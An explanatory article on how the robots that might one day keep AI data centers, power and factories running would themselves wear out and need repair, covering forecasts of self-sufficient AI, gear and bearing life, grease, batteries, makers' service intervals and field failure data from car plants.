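# Maintaining the robots that maintain AI infrastructure

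## Why robots that do upkeep need upkeep themselves

Robot maintenance consists of charging and cleaning robots, replacing worn parts, and restoring their accuracy afterward. In factories, people do most of this work. Maintenance also matters to the question of whether AI systems could one day keep their own data centers, power plants and factories running without human labor, because the robots doing the physical work would wear out too.

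A robot arm on a wheeled base might replace failed servers by pulling each one out of its rack and sliding in a new one. After some thousands of hours, the gearbox in its wrist has worn, the gripper wobbles by a few millimeters, and the arm begins to miss the latches. If the building is staffed, a technician replaces the wrist. Otherwise the robot stops, failed servers stay in their racks, and the hall loses computing capacity at the rate servers fail.

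Companies are already working on robotic maintenance of data centers. SoftBank, the Japanese telecommunications company, announced a cableless server rack in September 2025 so that robots could install servers and swap faulty ones, according to Robotics and Automation News' *SoftBank develops ‘robot-friendly’ server rack to enable automation at data centers*. Meta has been testing two dual-armed robots from the start-up Watney Robotics for cabling work in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, describes them as slower than human technicians and still under supervision. Meta's workers also complain of downtime for recharging and of having to move some machines between buildings by hand. For now, people still do the upkeep on such robots, and Watney has advertised for human technicians, at $80,000 to $130,000 a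 year, to keep its robots running around the clock.

### Self-sufficient AI and its stages

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems with enough physical infrastructure that, if every human died at once, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The infrastructure includes chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

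Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose an AI could run a power plant through robots, but people still do the physical work there. If the people vanished, the AI might not be able to build and deploy the robots in time to save the grid, though Cotra allows that it might find a clever solution. The definition also includes the word "indefinitely", which rules out an AI population that has many robots but cannot repair or replace them, since it would last only until they wore out.

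In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set out three thresholds for the automation of any sector, and defined them by what happens to output when the people leave:

- Adequacy is the point at which removing all humans first costs less than 100% of output. Farming has not reached it. Tractors and harvesters multiply what a farmer can do, but with no people at all they would sit in the yard.
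- Parity is the point at which removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the humans would. People may still be better at many of the subtasks.
- Supremacy is the point at which output would rise if the humans left. Chess is already like this, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, by which she means the whole chain of chips, chip factories, their equipment suppliers and power plants. She expects research to cross them sooner. Production would then follow mainly through rolling AI out to enough places and "manufacturing enough actuators for it to operate". (Cotra uses "actuators" loosely, for robots and other machines that an AI can move. In robotics the word has a narrower meaning, which comes up below.)

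The number of robots a factory can keep in service depends on how long each one lasts. A factory that makes 10,000 robots a year, each lasting two years, can sustain at most 20,000 working robots, because at that point every new robot replaces one that has worn out. If repair extends the working life to ten years, the same factory can sustain 100,000.

Wear also complicates the idea of adequacy. If a data center's robots run for eight months before their wrists fail, the data center has some output without people for those eight months and, a while later, none. Cotra's own judgment about research also involves time, since she thinks that today's AI agents would probably grind to a halt within weeks if left to do it alone. For physical work, it seems best to ask "adequate for how long?", and the answer depends partly on the condition of the robots.

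Infrastructure autonomy is the degree to which the data centers, power, robots and chip supply that AI depends on run without human labor. Discussions of it usually cover four stages. The first is data-center upkeep, which means replacing and cleaning servers, cables and cooling equipment. Meta is now trialing robots for this work. The second is power upkeep, which means doing the same for generators, lines and transformers. Robots have so far done more to build power infrastructure than to maintain it. *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) describes machines that are helping to build solar power for a Meta campus. The third is robot production in factories without workers. Epoch AI, a research group that has studied how fast output could grow, notes that there are very few humanoids at present. The fourth is a closed chip supply, which would run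 from the quartz mine to the finished processor with no human input. Closure is the engineering term for the share of its own parts and materials that an industrial system can make.

The server robot's wrist has no obvious place in that list. All four stages use robots, so they all involve fleet maintenance, meaning everything that keeps a group of robots working.

### Failure, repair and availability

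The engineering textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* defines failure as the end of an item's ability to perform its specified function, and adds that the term is meaningless without a performance specification. A robot wrist with two millimeters of play, for example, has failed if the robot plugs in optical fibers, but not if it carries crates. The textbook also separates wear-out, in which the failure rate climbs as the item ages, from failures caused by misuse or a design weakness. Repair brings the item back within its specification, whether by mending a part or replacing it.

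Most of these parts are in the actuators. An actuator moves a joint and usually consists of a motor, a reducer, bearings, a sensor and control electronics. The reducer is a precision gearbox that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. The worn part in the server robot's wrist is its reducer.

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the total operating hours of a group of machines divided by the number of failures. If 100 robots run for 1,000 hours each and ten of them fail, the MTBF is 100,000 / 10, or 10,000 hours. But no robot in the group has run for more than 1,000 hours, so we can't conclude from the MTBF that any of them would last 10,000. If the wrists wear out at 6,000 hours, most of the fleet will stop at around that age, even though the MTBF measured when the robots were new was 10,000 hours.

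Mean time to repair, or MTTR, is the average time from a failure until the machine works again. Availability combines the two into the share of time that a machine can work:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

If a robot has a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 10,000 hours and a technician fixes each fault in eight hours, its availability is 10,000 / 10,008, or 99.9%. If a spare wrist takes six weeks to arrive, the mean time to repair (MTTR) rises to about 1,000 hours and availability drops to 90.9%, even though the robot fails no more often. If no repair ever comes, MTTR has no upper limit and availability falls toward zero. Some engineers leave the wait for parts out of MTTR and count it separately as downtime. For a fleet with no people around it, it is more useful to include the wait in MTTR, because it may well be longer than the repair work.

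### Five levels of maintenance

Whether robots can maintain robots depends on the job, because some jobs are much harder than others. The jobs can be sorted into five levels of increasing difficulty, illustrated here with examples from the server robot.

1. Energy and consumables. The robot drives to its charger, and another robot wipes its camera lens or fits new rubber pads to its gripper.
2. Exchange of modules. Another robot unbolts the whole wrist, disconnects it and bolts on a spare from the storeroom. It doesn't need to know what went wrong inside.
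3. Recalibration. The new wrist doesn't sit exactly as the old one did, so the control software needs fresh measurements of where the joint's zero position lies. Without them the gripper goes confidently to the wrong place.
4. Repair inside a module. Somebody, or something, opens the old wrist, finds the worn bearing or gear, replaces it, adds grease and closes the seals without letting dirt in.
5. Making the parts. A factory cuts and grinds the gears, hardens the bearing steel, winds the motor and produces the chips in the sensor.

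Whether a fleet can maintain itself before or after some other stage of autonomy depends on which maintenance tasks are counted. Charging and module exchange need a working robot, a suitable design and a full storeroom, and a single data center could have all three while people still run the power grid. But a plant that can make gears, bearings and motors for repairs can make most of a new robot, so making spare parts is unlikely to arrive long before robot production. It also depends on a supply of chips for the sensors and controllers.

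The lower levels also depend on the upper ones, but with a delay. If the 100 robots from the earlier example each run 8,000 hours a year with an MTBF of 10,000 hours, they have 80 failures a year. If each failure uses up one module, a storeroom with 240 modules of the right kinds lasts three years. Until then, the fleet looks self-maintaining. After that, somebody has to repair the old modules or make new ones.

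### Do forecasts leave robot upkeep out?

Some people who write about AI running its own infrastructure do consider that the robots will break. Cotra writes that AI systems would have to "continuously battle entropy", repairing and eventually replacing the infrastructure that sustains them, which by her definition includes the robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she lists the maintenance and manufacturing of robots among the jobs to automate, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, worries about a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a ground-down elbow motor.

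Cotra, however, doesn't give robot repair a separate stage or threshold. It falls under AI production, along with mines and chip factories, so her scheme doesn't show whether a robot that can change another robot's wrist should come early or late. Economic estimates of robot labor, such as those by the research group Forethought and the writer Benjamin Todd, differ on whether they include the cost of maintenance.

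Engineers who build data-center robots mostly discuss the robots' own upkeep in passing. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes prototypes at Microsoft that unplug, inspect and clean optical transceivers, the plug-in units that connect network equipment to fiber cables. It proposes a scale of automation modeled on the one for self-driving cars. At the highest level, every repair in the data center happens without human supervision. "Self-maintaining" here describes the data center, and the scale has no level for the upkeep of the robots. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* likewise sets out a program for robots that handle data-center hardware from rack assembly to removal, but does not mention who services the robots.

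Still, Hong and colleagues had noticed the problem. They prefer small robots with common parts to one large humanoid, partly because small ones are easier to repair, and they want to avoid a future in which today's technicians become "the technicians of robots". Watney's job advertisement suggests this is already happening. Laboratory automation has a similar gap. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) argues that most automated laboratories still rely on human "care", such as refilling supplies, checking that things are in place and troubleshooting, and proposes that designers make operating without it a goal in its own right.

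In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) estimates the maintenance needed for a one-megawatt data center in orbit, and lists the maintenance robots in the same failure table as the computers and pumps. The design has twelve major robot units or sets of joints, each of which would fail about once in ten years, so the operator should expect about 1.2 such failures a year. Each failure would take 8 to 20 robot-hours to repair, compared with 1 to 1.5 for a computer module. These figures are planning assumptions, since nobody has flown such a system, but they put the robots among the slowest things on board to repair.

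Turyshev also addresses the problem that every repair robot seems to need another robot to repair it. Robots can repair one another, provided that enough of them are working at any one time. With four robots, each available 95% of the time, at least two are working 99.95% of the time if their failures are independent. Turyshev calls this estimate optimistic, because a software fault or a dead power supply can stop all four together. The design therefore adds tow points that work without power, removable joint and camera modules, fixed arms that can repair mobile robots, a complete spare robot, and a visiting spacecraft that can replace the whole set, with human help as the last resort. Space agencies and companies have demonstrated some of the required capabilities, including docking and, on the International Space Station, battery exchange by a remotely operated arm. Turyshev points out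 that none of those missions has repaired a disabled maintenance robot.

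## What wears out in a robot, and after how many hours

A factory arm usually has six joints and a humanoid has twenty or more. Each joint has an actuator, grease, seals, a brake, and cables that bend whenever it moves. Motoman, Yaskawa's robot brand, publishes instructions for replacing all six motors and six reducers of its GP10 arm, along with three timing belts, three wiring harnesses, and a battery unit. The list is a fair guide to which parts the maker expects to fail.

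A reducer wears with load and revolutions, a cable wears with bending, and a battery loses capacity even in storage. A lifetime in hours therefore means little unless the load and speed are stated too.

### Motor, brake and encoder

The motor is one of the more durable parts. Robot makers mostly use brushless motors, in which electronics switch the current, so there are no sliding contacts to wear away. Heat slowly breaks down the insulation on the windings, and the shaft bearings eventually roughen. A failing motor runs hot or vibrates, and may no longer deliver its full torque. Haas' *HRP 2 Mechanical Unit Operators Manual*, which contains FANUC's instructions for a family of six-axis arms, lists causes of overheating other than a bad motor, including a warm room, a wrong load setting, trouble in the gears, and a brake that fails to release. FANUC's test is to fit another motor and see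 whether the average current falls.

The brake holds the joint still when the power is off. Its friction surface wears, oil can get in and make it slip, and the relay that controls it can stick. With any of these faults, the arm sags when the power goes off. FANUC tolerates a drop of 5 millimeters at the hand, which would be enough to jam a server halfway out of its rack.

The encoder is the sensor that measures the position of the motor shaft. On these FANUC arms, four ordinary C-size batteries preserve the position data while the controller is off. If they run flat, the zero position of each joint is lost and somebody has to restore it. Futrell (2024), in *Maintenance and Troubleshooting for 6-Axis Robot Arms*, warns that the controller has to stay on while the batteries are out, because switching it off then also erases the positions. A reader of the article recalled taking over four FANUC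 robots after two years without maintenance. All the backup batteries were dead, and every robot needed its zero positions set again.

According to Toshiba's *Maintenance Manual*, these batteries lose little charge while the robot is running and much more while it is off. They would therefore drain more slowly in a fleet that works around the clock than in spare robots kept in a storeroom.

The encoder itself can also fail, making the joint vibrate or stop in the wrong place. FANUC's remedy for a failed encoder or a worn brake is to replace the whole motor. This is convenient for a robot doing the repair, since swapping one module fixes three kinds of failure.

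### How a strain wave gear works

Many robot joints, especially in lighter arms, use a reducer called a strain wave gear, or harmonic drive after the company that sells the best-known version. It has three parts:

- The wave generator is an oval plug inside a thin ball bearing. The motor turns it.
- The flexspline is a thin steel cup with teeth around the outside of its rim. It fits over the wave generator, which pushes the rim into an oval.
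- The circular spline is a rigid ring with teeth on the inside. It surrounds the flexspline and has two more teeth than the flexspline does.

The oval rim reaches the ring only at the two ends of its long axis, so the teeth mesh in two opposite places and don't touch in between. As the motor turns the wave generator, the long axis rotates and the two meshing places move with it. Because the flexspline has two fewer teeth than the ring, each full turn of the motor moves it only two teeth in the opposite direction. If the flexspline has 200 teeth and the ring 202, that is a hundredth of a turn, so the motor has to turn 100 times to turn the arm once.

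Harmonic Drive's *Cup Type Component Sets & Housed Units* describes a tooth design in which up to 30% of the teeth are in contact at once. This makes the gear stiff for its size and leaves no play between the teeth, so a small gear can position an arm accurately.

The flexspline normally survives even though it bends twice for every turn of the motor, or about 1.7 billion times in 7,000 hours at 2,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). Machine Design's *Strain Wave Gearing*, a guide sponsored by Harmonic Drive, explains that designers set the gear's torque limits to keep the stress in the flexspline far below its endurance limit, the level under which repeated bending does not crack the metal. The teeth also wear slowly, because they move past each other fastest where they aren't touching and hardly at all where they mesh.

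The ball bearing in the wave generator has no such protection. Each passing ball presses on a tiny patch of the track, and after enough passes the metal cracks and flakes off, as in any ball bearing. Harmonic Drive therefore bases the life rating of the whole gear on this bearing.

The teeth can also fail. *Comprehensive Analysis of Major Fault-to-Failure Mechanisms in Harmonic Drives* (Guida, Bertolino and colleagues, 2024) shows pitted flexspline teeth from the shoulder of a UR5, a light arm built to work beside people. One damaged joint doesn't give a failure rate, and an overload may have caused the damage. Still, the maker's life ratings apply to a gear that was assembled correctly and never overloaded, and the gear in a working robot may not meet those conditions.

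### How load and speed set the life

The life of a ball bearing falls with the cube of its load:

life = (C / P)³

Here P is the load on the bearing, C is its load rating, and the life is in millions of revolutions. "Life" means L10 life, the point by which 10% of a batch should have failed. For a complete gear, Harmonic Drive turns this into hours:

L10 = rated L10 × (rated torque / average torque)³ × (2,000 rpm / average motor speed)

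Harmonic Drive rates the L10 life of its standard CSF series at 7,000 hours and that of its high-torque CSG series at 10,000 hours. Both figures assume the motor constantly turns at 2,000 rpm under rated torque.

Halving the load multiplies the life by 2³, or eight. The 7,000-hour gear then has an L10 of 56,000 hours, more than six years of nonstop running. A load 26% above the rating cuts the life in half. Speed matters less, since halving it only doubles the life.

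Harmonic Drive's *Reducer Catalog* gives a realistic example in which a joint repeatedly accelerates, moves steadily, brakes and pauses. Its average torque is 319 newton-meters, slightly above the gear's rating of 294, but its motor averages 1,440 rpm, below the rated 2,000. The L10 is 7,000 × (294/319)³ × (2,000/1,440), or about 7,610 hours, because the slower speed slightly more than offsets the extra torque.

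The catalog calculates the average torque in this formula by cubing each torque, weighting it by how far the gear turns under it, and taking the cube root of the weighted average, so the heaviest loads count the most. Suppose a gear makes half its turns at full rated torque and the other half with almost no load. Its average torque is 79% of the rating, and it lasts twice as long as it would at constant full torque. An ordinary average would be half the rating, which would suggest eight times the life. A robot that lifts heavy servers and returns empty-handed therefore gains much less gear life from the return trip than an ordinary average would suggest.

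L10 describes a single gearbox, but a robot has many. If a robot has 20 independent gearboxes and each has reached its L10, the chance that none has failed is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

So only about 12% of such robots would get that far without a gearbox failure, and the average robot would have had two. In practice, gearbox failures aren't fully independent, because the joints of one robot are exposed to the same heat and collisions. The gearboxes also don't all carry their rated load, and a humanoid's knee is loaded much more heavily than its neck.

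Most gearboxes outlast their L10 by a wide margin. Harmonic Drive puts the median life, L50, at five times L10, which is 35,000 hours for the CSF series and 50,000 for the CSG. Engineers usually describe bearing life with a Weibull distribution, in which the share of bearings still working at time t is

exp(−(t/η)^β)

where η sets the time scale and β shows how tightly the failures cluster. The two published points, 90% working at L10 and 50% at five times L10, give a β of about 1.17. That is a low value. If β were exactly 1, failures would strike at random regardless of age. With the same curve, the first failure among 20 gearboxes at full rated load has a median time of about 0.39 × L10, or 2,700 hours for the CSF series.

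This makes it hard to decide when to replace a gearbox. A fleet that replaced every one at 7,000 hours would throw away nine good gearboxes for each bad one, and more than half of the discarded ones would have lasted past 35,000 hours. That might be acceptable with a factory nearby, but without resupply the spares would quickly run out. The alternative is to replace each gearbox when it shows signs of wear, but those can be hard to see.

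### Hidden wear and sudden damage

Guida and colleagues point out that a robot's controller can make a worn bearing hard to notice. When friction in a joint rises, the controller sends more current to the motor, so the arm keeps following its path and the robot seems to work normally while the damage grows. They suggest watching for vibration and for a gap between the joint's commanded and actual positions, which a computer can do without taking the joint apart. It's harder to learn what the warning signs look like, because industrial robots often run for tens of thousands of hours between failures and so produce few examples.

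A collision can damage a robot joint as much in a fraction of a second as wear does over years. At eight to nine times the rated torque, the teeth of a moving strain wave gear can skip past each other, which engineers call ratcheting. The flexspline may then sit off-center, which makes the joint vibrate and wear quickly. If the motor is standing still, the flexspline buckles at 16 to 17 times the rated torque and soon fails.

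Smaller shocks add up. Harmonic Drive allows the flexspline 10,000 bends under impact loads over its life. In the catalog's example, a 0.15-second emergency stop with the motor turning at 1,680 rpm uses about 8.4 of those bends, so the gear can take about 1,190 such stops. That is plenty for a robot that makes one emergency stop a week, but a robot that makes ten a day would reach the limit in four months.

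A bad repair can shorten a gear's life too. In *Research on the Axial Assembly Stress and Fatigue Life*, Du, Qiu and colleagues (2026) calculated the stress in flexsplines mounted slightly out of place along the gear's axis, and ran fatigue tests to see how the error affects the number of rotations a gear survives. A robot that rebuilds gearboxes would need to control that position closely.

Each joint also needs bearings to carry the arm's weight, often a ring of crossed rollers at the output. These wear much like the ball bearing, except that the exponent for rollers is 10/3 instead of 3.

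### Grease, seals and cables

Harmonic Drive's life curves leave out the life of the lubricant. The 56,000 hours from the half-load example therefore assume that somebody keeps the grease in good condition. A strain wave gear needs it in three places: between the teeth, inside the ball bearing, and between that bearing and the flexspline. Guida and colleagues model its decay as the sum of two effects:

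decay rate = A·exp(−E/RT) + B·C

The first term is chemical aging, which speeds up steeply as the temperature T rises. E is the energy the reaction needs, R is the gas constant, and A depends on the grease. The second term is dirt, where C is the amount of debris in the grease and B is how much harm it does. The two kinds of damage worsen each other because one filling of grease usually serves the whole gear. Metal flakes from a pitted tooth travel to the ball bearing and damage it, which produces more flakes.

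A joint with old grease may become noisy or move at an uneven speed. FANUC warns that near 0 °C, cold grease can make a joint stiff enough at start-up to set off a false collision alarm. Letting the arm warm up for a few minutes fixes this.

Seals keep the grease in and the dust out. Dust scratches the lip of a rotating seal, and a careless technician can pinch a rubber ring when reassembling a joint. The first sign of a damaged seal is usually a film of oil around the joint. If the oil reaches the motor, it can make the brake slip, and the motor may need to be replaced.

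Repeated bending and twisting break the fine copper strands in a cable one by one. At first the broken ends still touch in most of the arm's positions, so the arm may shake only in a few. FANUC's manual gives an optional conduit that carries cables through the wrist a life of two years or 1.2 million movements, whichever comes first. At one movement every 30 seconds, the conduit reaches 1.2 million movements in 10,000 hours. Twisting the wrist more than 190 degrees in either direction shortens the life of the cables inside.

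Many of these faults have similar symptoms. FANUC's troubleshooting table links vibration to loose floor bolts, a weak floor, too much load, damaged gears, bad grease, a faulty encoder, a failing motor, a broken wire, low supply voltage and electrical noise from a nearby machine. A repair robot therefore has to diagnose the fault as well as replace the part.

### Makers' service intervals

Robot makers base their maintenance schedules on this wear. The schedule in the Haas manual applies to FANUC arms. Yaskawa sets similar grease intervals for its MH180 and other arms, and Mitsubishi Electric calls for an overhaul of the whole arm. Schneider Electric's *Maintenance Plan* covers a different type of robot, with light arms joined in parallel.

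| Maker | Work | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC | Replace encoder backup batteries | 1 year, regardless of hours |
| FANUC | Replace grease and oil | 11,520 hours or 3 years |
| FANUC | Replace cable inside the arm | 15,360 hours or 4 years |
| FANUC | Overhaul | 30,720 hours or 8 years |
| Yaskawa | Refill grease | 6,000 hours |
| Yaskawa | Replace grease | 12,000 hours |
| Yaskawa | Replace wiring harness | 24,000 hours |
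| Yaskawa | Replace encoder backup battery | 36,000 hours, or when an alarm appears |
| Mitsubishi Electric | Overhaul the arm | 24,000 hours |
| Schneider Electric | Replace main gearboxes and motors | 20,000 hours |
| Schneider Electric | Replace upper arms | 40,000 hours or 1,000 emergency stops |

These are planned service times, not failure times. Many arms would run well past them, and some will break down sooner. The makers agree fairly closely on grease, at 11,520 and 12,000 hours, and call for major work between 20,000 and 31,000 hours. They differ most on the backup battery.

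FANUC's calendar figures assume 3,840 hours of work a year, or about two shifts on working days. A FANUC robot running continuously would work 8,760 hours a year and need new grease after 16 months, a new arm cable after 21 months and an overhaul after three and a half years. A Yaskawa robot on the same schedule would need its grease refilled every eight months.

Schneider Electric seals the grease in for the life of the gearbox and replaces the gearbox at 20,000 hours. This eliminates regreasing, one of the messier jobs, and swapping a module is probably easier for a robot. However, the fleet uses up whole gearboxes where it might have used a few hundred milliliters of grease. Lighter loads can also lengthen maintenance intervals. To get an L10 life of 20,000 hours from a strain wave gear rated for 7,000, a designer has to keep the average torque at about 70% of the rated torque.

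### The drive battery

A stationary robot arm runs on wall power, but a mobile robot carries a lithium-ion battery pack, which may wear out before anything in the robot's joints.

Lithium-ion cells age in two ways. Calendar aging continues even when the robot is idle. The liquid inside the cell reacts with the negative electrode and builds up a film, which traps lithium that would otherwise carry charge. Heat speeds this up, and so does leaving the cell fully charged. Cycle aging comes from use. The electrodes swell and shrink as lithium moves in and out, and over time they crack. Charging a cold cell too fast does more damage, because metallic lithium can form on the negative electrode.

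Manufacturers often count a battery pack as worn out when it holds 80% of its original charge. By then the robot has to return to its charger sooner. An old pack also has more internal resistance, so its voltage dips further when the motors draw a heavy current. The robot may walk normally and then shut down with charge still in the pack when it lifts something.

The number of full charges a battery pack can take depends largely on its chemistry. Nickel-based cells, which store more energy per kilogram and so suit humanoids, are commonly rated for 500 to 1,000 full cycles. Lithium iron phosphate cells are heavier but often last 2,000 or more.

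If a humanoid runs for two hours per charge on a nickel-based pack when new, and the pack lasts 1,000 cycles, it provides about 1,800 hours of work, allowing for gradual loss of capacity. A humanoid that works 8,000 hours a year, swapping packs as they run down, would use up more than four packs a year. A wheeled robot can carry a bigger, heavier battery. If it runs for eight hours per charge and its iron phosphate pack lasts 3,000 cycles, the pack provides about 21,600 hours with the same allowance for lost capacity, which is close to the number of hours after which the robot's arm needs an overhaul.

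Calendar aging also limits how many spare packs are worth storing. Cool storage at partial charge slows aging but doesn't stop it, so if a fleet had ten years' worth of packs on the shelf, the last ones would be noticeably weaker before any robot used them.

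## How often industrial robots fail in service

Robot makers claim a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 40,000 to 100,000 hours for their factory arms. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, quotes a boast based on such numbers, that a new robot "will run up to 43 years before it fails". Even 100,000 hours lasts 43 years only if the robot works about 2,300 hours a year, or little more than one shift on working days. It is also wrong to treat an MTBF as a lifetime.

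According to *The Review of Reliability Factors Related to Industrial Robots* (2020), a typical arm works for 10 to 15 years before worn gears, bearings and brakes make it inaccurate. FANUC's service schedule assumes 3,840 hours of use a year. At that rate, a typical arm would last 38,000 to 58,000 hours, so most arms would wear out long before they reached 100,000 hours.

An MTBF is more useful for predicting how many failures a fleet will have. If 1,000 arms run all year, they accumulate 8.76 million hours. At an MTBF of 100,000 hours, they would have about 88 failures, or one every four days. At 40,000 hours, they would have 219, or one every 40 hours. Both MTBFs are the makers' own figures and apply to arms that aren't yet old.

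### Early failures, random failures and wear-out

A machine's failure rate often follows a bathtub-shaped curve as it ages. The rate is high at first because bad solder joints and badly fitted seals tend to cause failures within weeks. It then stays low and steady for years, while failures come from collisions, power surges and other accidents that can happen at any age. It rises again as gears, bearings and cables wear out.

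On the flat stretch, the chance that a machine is still working after t hours is

exp(−t / MTBF)

With an MTBF of 100,000 hours, 96% of arms would run for a year of 3,840 hours without a failure. If the failure rate stayed constant indefinitely, 37% would reach 100,000 hours without one. But an MTBF measured in the first few years doesn't show when the failure rate will start to rise, which the owner of a ten-year-old robot needs to know.

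The first industrial robots, the Unimates, followed the whole curve. According to *The Review of Reliability Factors*, their MTBF was 500 hours, but they were still available 98% of the time because a repair took only about eight hours. Makers later adopted a standard for testing robots before shipping them, so that early failures would happen at the plant. The next generation reached an MTBF of about 8,000 hours. The standard also covers rebuilt robots, since a rebuild can introduce the same faults as the original assembly. An operator that rebuilt its own robots would have to set aside time for these tests.

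In *The robot reliability design and improvement method*, Sakai and Amasaka (2007) analyzed defects in Toyota's robots with Weibull curves, whose shape parameter β shows which part of the bathtub curve a failure belongs to. If β is below 1, the failure rate falls with age, and the remedy is to screen out bad components. If β is well above 1, the part is wearing out, and the owner needs to estimate its lifetime to replace it in time. The analysis covered 300 robots on a car assembly line, and their mean time between failures (MTBF) rose to about 30,000 hours.

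Early failures can dominate a machine's record, as they do for one kind of robot that already works in data centers. Large archives keep their tapes in libraries, where a robot fetches cartridges and loads them into drives. For the robots in one model of library, *A Data-Assisted Reliability Model for Carrier-Assisted Cold Data Storage Systems* (2019) found a β of 0.76 and an average of about 580,000 exchanges before a critical failure. By the same curve, a tenth of the robots would fail within 25,000 exchanges and half within about 300,000. A few very long-lived robots pull the average up. The failure rate of the group can drop even if no single robot gets better with age. If some robots have a hidden flaw and fail soon, those still running are mostly sound.

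Which failures are included can therefore change an MTBF a good deal. Bai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Fault data screening and failure rate prediction framework-based bathtub curve*, fitted a bathtub curve to an industrial robot's fault records to find when early failures end, and used it to screen the data. That is reasonable for predicting how a mature robot will behave, but a fleet that keeps adding new robots or rebuilding old ones will keep having early failures.

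In Plant Services' *High-tech solutions for high-tech assets*, two maintenance consultants argue that scheduled maintenance hardly helps. They describe an analysis of a six-axis robot that listed more than 250 ways it could fail, 97% of them random. They conclude that scheduled work can deal with 3% at best, and that needless inspections cause new faults through human error. The warning about inspections is sensible, but the 3% is misleading because it counts the ways a robot can fail, not how often each one happens. A cable that wears out on every robot has the same weight as a chip fault that affects one in a thousand. The consultants were also promoting a monitoring system.

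### The arm and its cell

A factory arm works inside a cell. The cell also contains a gripper or tool, clamps that hold the workpiece, conveyors that bring it, sensors, and often a light curtain, which stops the arm when somebody reaches in. If the cell needs every one of these, their failure rates add up:

1 / MTBF of cell = 1 / MTBF of arm + 1 / MTBF of gripper + …

Suppose an arm with an MTBF of 50,000 hours shares its cell with ten other devices, each with an MTBF of 1,000 hours. The cell then stops about every 100 hours, and the arm causes one stop in 500.

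Real cells may stop much more often than that. Sickler reports that the average robot cell works 88% of the time and stops every 87 minutes, which would make the average stop about 12 minutes long. In data from more than 400 factories, according to the same article, 80% of the stops came from conveyors, sensors, paint guns and other equipment besides the robot. Sickler was president of Tend.ai, which sold monitoring for robot cells, and so had a commercial reason to stress how often the cells stop.

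The sources of these numbers are weaker than the article suggests. It credits the 88% and the 87 minutes to research in the International Journal of Performability Engineering. The most likely source is a 2015 case study in that journal of the reliability and maintainability of an industrial robot system. If so, the figures for the "average" cell come from one particular installation.

The figure of 400 factories is probably a mistake for 400 robots. *Imaging technology for robot maintenance and calibration* (Starr, Kennedy and Wynne, 1994) drew on the records of more than 400 robots from five makers, used in car production for welding, sealing and handling parts. Robot failures caused 20% of the downtime on automated lines. Of that 20%, positional failures, in which the arm no longer went where it should, caused 45%, and drive faults caused 25%. Sickler gives the same three percentages but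 applies them to the number of stops instead of the time lost. The data are more than thirty years old, and two of the production lines used hydraulic robots.

Positional failures led to collisions, scrapped work and unplanned reprogramming. They accounted for nearly twice as much lost time as failures of gears, motors, brakes and other drive parts. A fleet that could swap any module but not restore a robot's accuracy would not have solved the larger of these two problems.

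There are newer figures from a single welding cell at a car-parts supplier in South Africa. Alaka, Mpofu and colleagues (2025), in *Developing reliability centered maintenance in automotive robotic welding machines*, report that it was available 70% to 72% of the time, against a target of 97%. Between 2020 and 2022 its maintenance staff logged 460 faults:

| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Water fault | 95 |
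| Tip dressing (recutting worn welding electrodes) | 80 |
| Clamp fault | 60 |
| Light curtain failure | 60 |
| Robot stuck | 50 |
| Part sensor failure | 35 |
| Weak weld | 30 |
| Part stuck | 20 |
| Incomplete weld spot | 15 |
| Weld spot out of position | 15 |

The only listed cause that mentions the robot is "robot stuck", at 11% of the total, and a jammed part can make a healthy robot stick. The downtime that Alaka and colleagues list by cause adds up to only about 77 hours over three years, far too little to explain an availability of 70%. The mix of faults is therefore more useful than the totals.

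The difference between arm and cell also helps explain why users and makers give different figures. In a Canadian survey from 2000, which *The Review of Reliability Factors* summarizes, users most often reported an MTBF of 500 to 1,000 hours, though only about half of the companies kept records. Users named software, human error and circuit boards as the main sources of failure. An operator's mistake stops production just as a broken gearbox does, but a maker has no reason to count it as a failure of the arm.

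### Seven years in a paint shop

Some of the better figures for individual arms come from a car plant's paint line. *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* (2015) used seven years of maintenance records to calculate each robot's chance of running for a given time without failing. Over 10,000 hours, that chance ranged from 15% for the worst robot to 62% for the best, and over 20,000 hours from 2% to 39%.

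The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so the formula for the flat stretch converts these chances back into MTBFs. They range from about 5,300 hours for the worst robot to about 21,000 for the best, which is still below the bottom of the makers' range. The assumption may not hold for every robot, because some may have begun to wear out over the seven years, and a single average can't show whether their failures bunched toward the end.

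*Replacement model for robots in automotive assembly plant* (Majid, Fudzin and Mokhtar, 2016), one of several related papers by the same research group, reports an MTBF of 5,280 hours and 99.41% availability for the worst robot. These figures imply that its failures were rare but long, with about 31 hours out of service each.

Such a robot is a bigger problem on a production line where every robot has to work. Fudzin and Majid (2015), in *Reliability and availability analysis for robot subsystem in automotive assembly plant*, calculated that the least reliable robot had a 38% chance of running 5,000 hours without a failure. For a group of robots in series, the chance was 2.8%, which corresponds to one breakdown somewhere in the group every 1,400 hours.

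*Study on robots failures in automotive painting line* (Majid and Fudzin, 2017) found that servo motors were the main cause of failures in the top-coat section, with a share of 0.20. A plant's records may also count encoder and brake faults as motor failures, because technicians replace the motor, encoder and brake together on some arms.

The most failure-prone robot on the line got an upgrade in its eleventh year. Fudzin (2017), in *Techno-Economics Replacement Model of Painting Robots in Automotive Manufacturing Plant*, compared the yearly cost of keeping it with that of a new one and proposed replacing it by the end of year 13. Factories can retire robots this way because they can buy new ones. A fleet without a supply of new robots would have to keep repairing the old ones well into their wear-out years. There is much less data on those years, partly because factories retire their robots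 before then.

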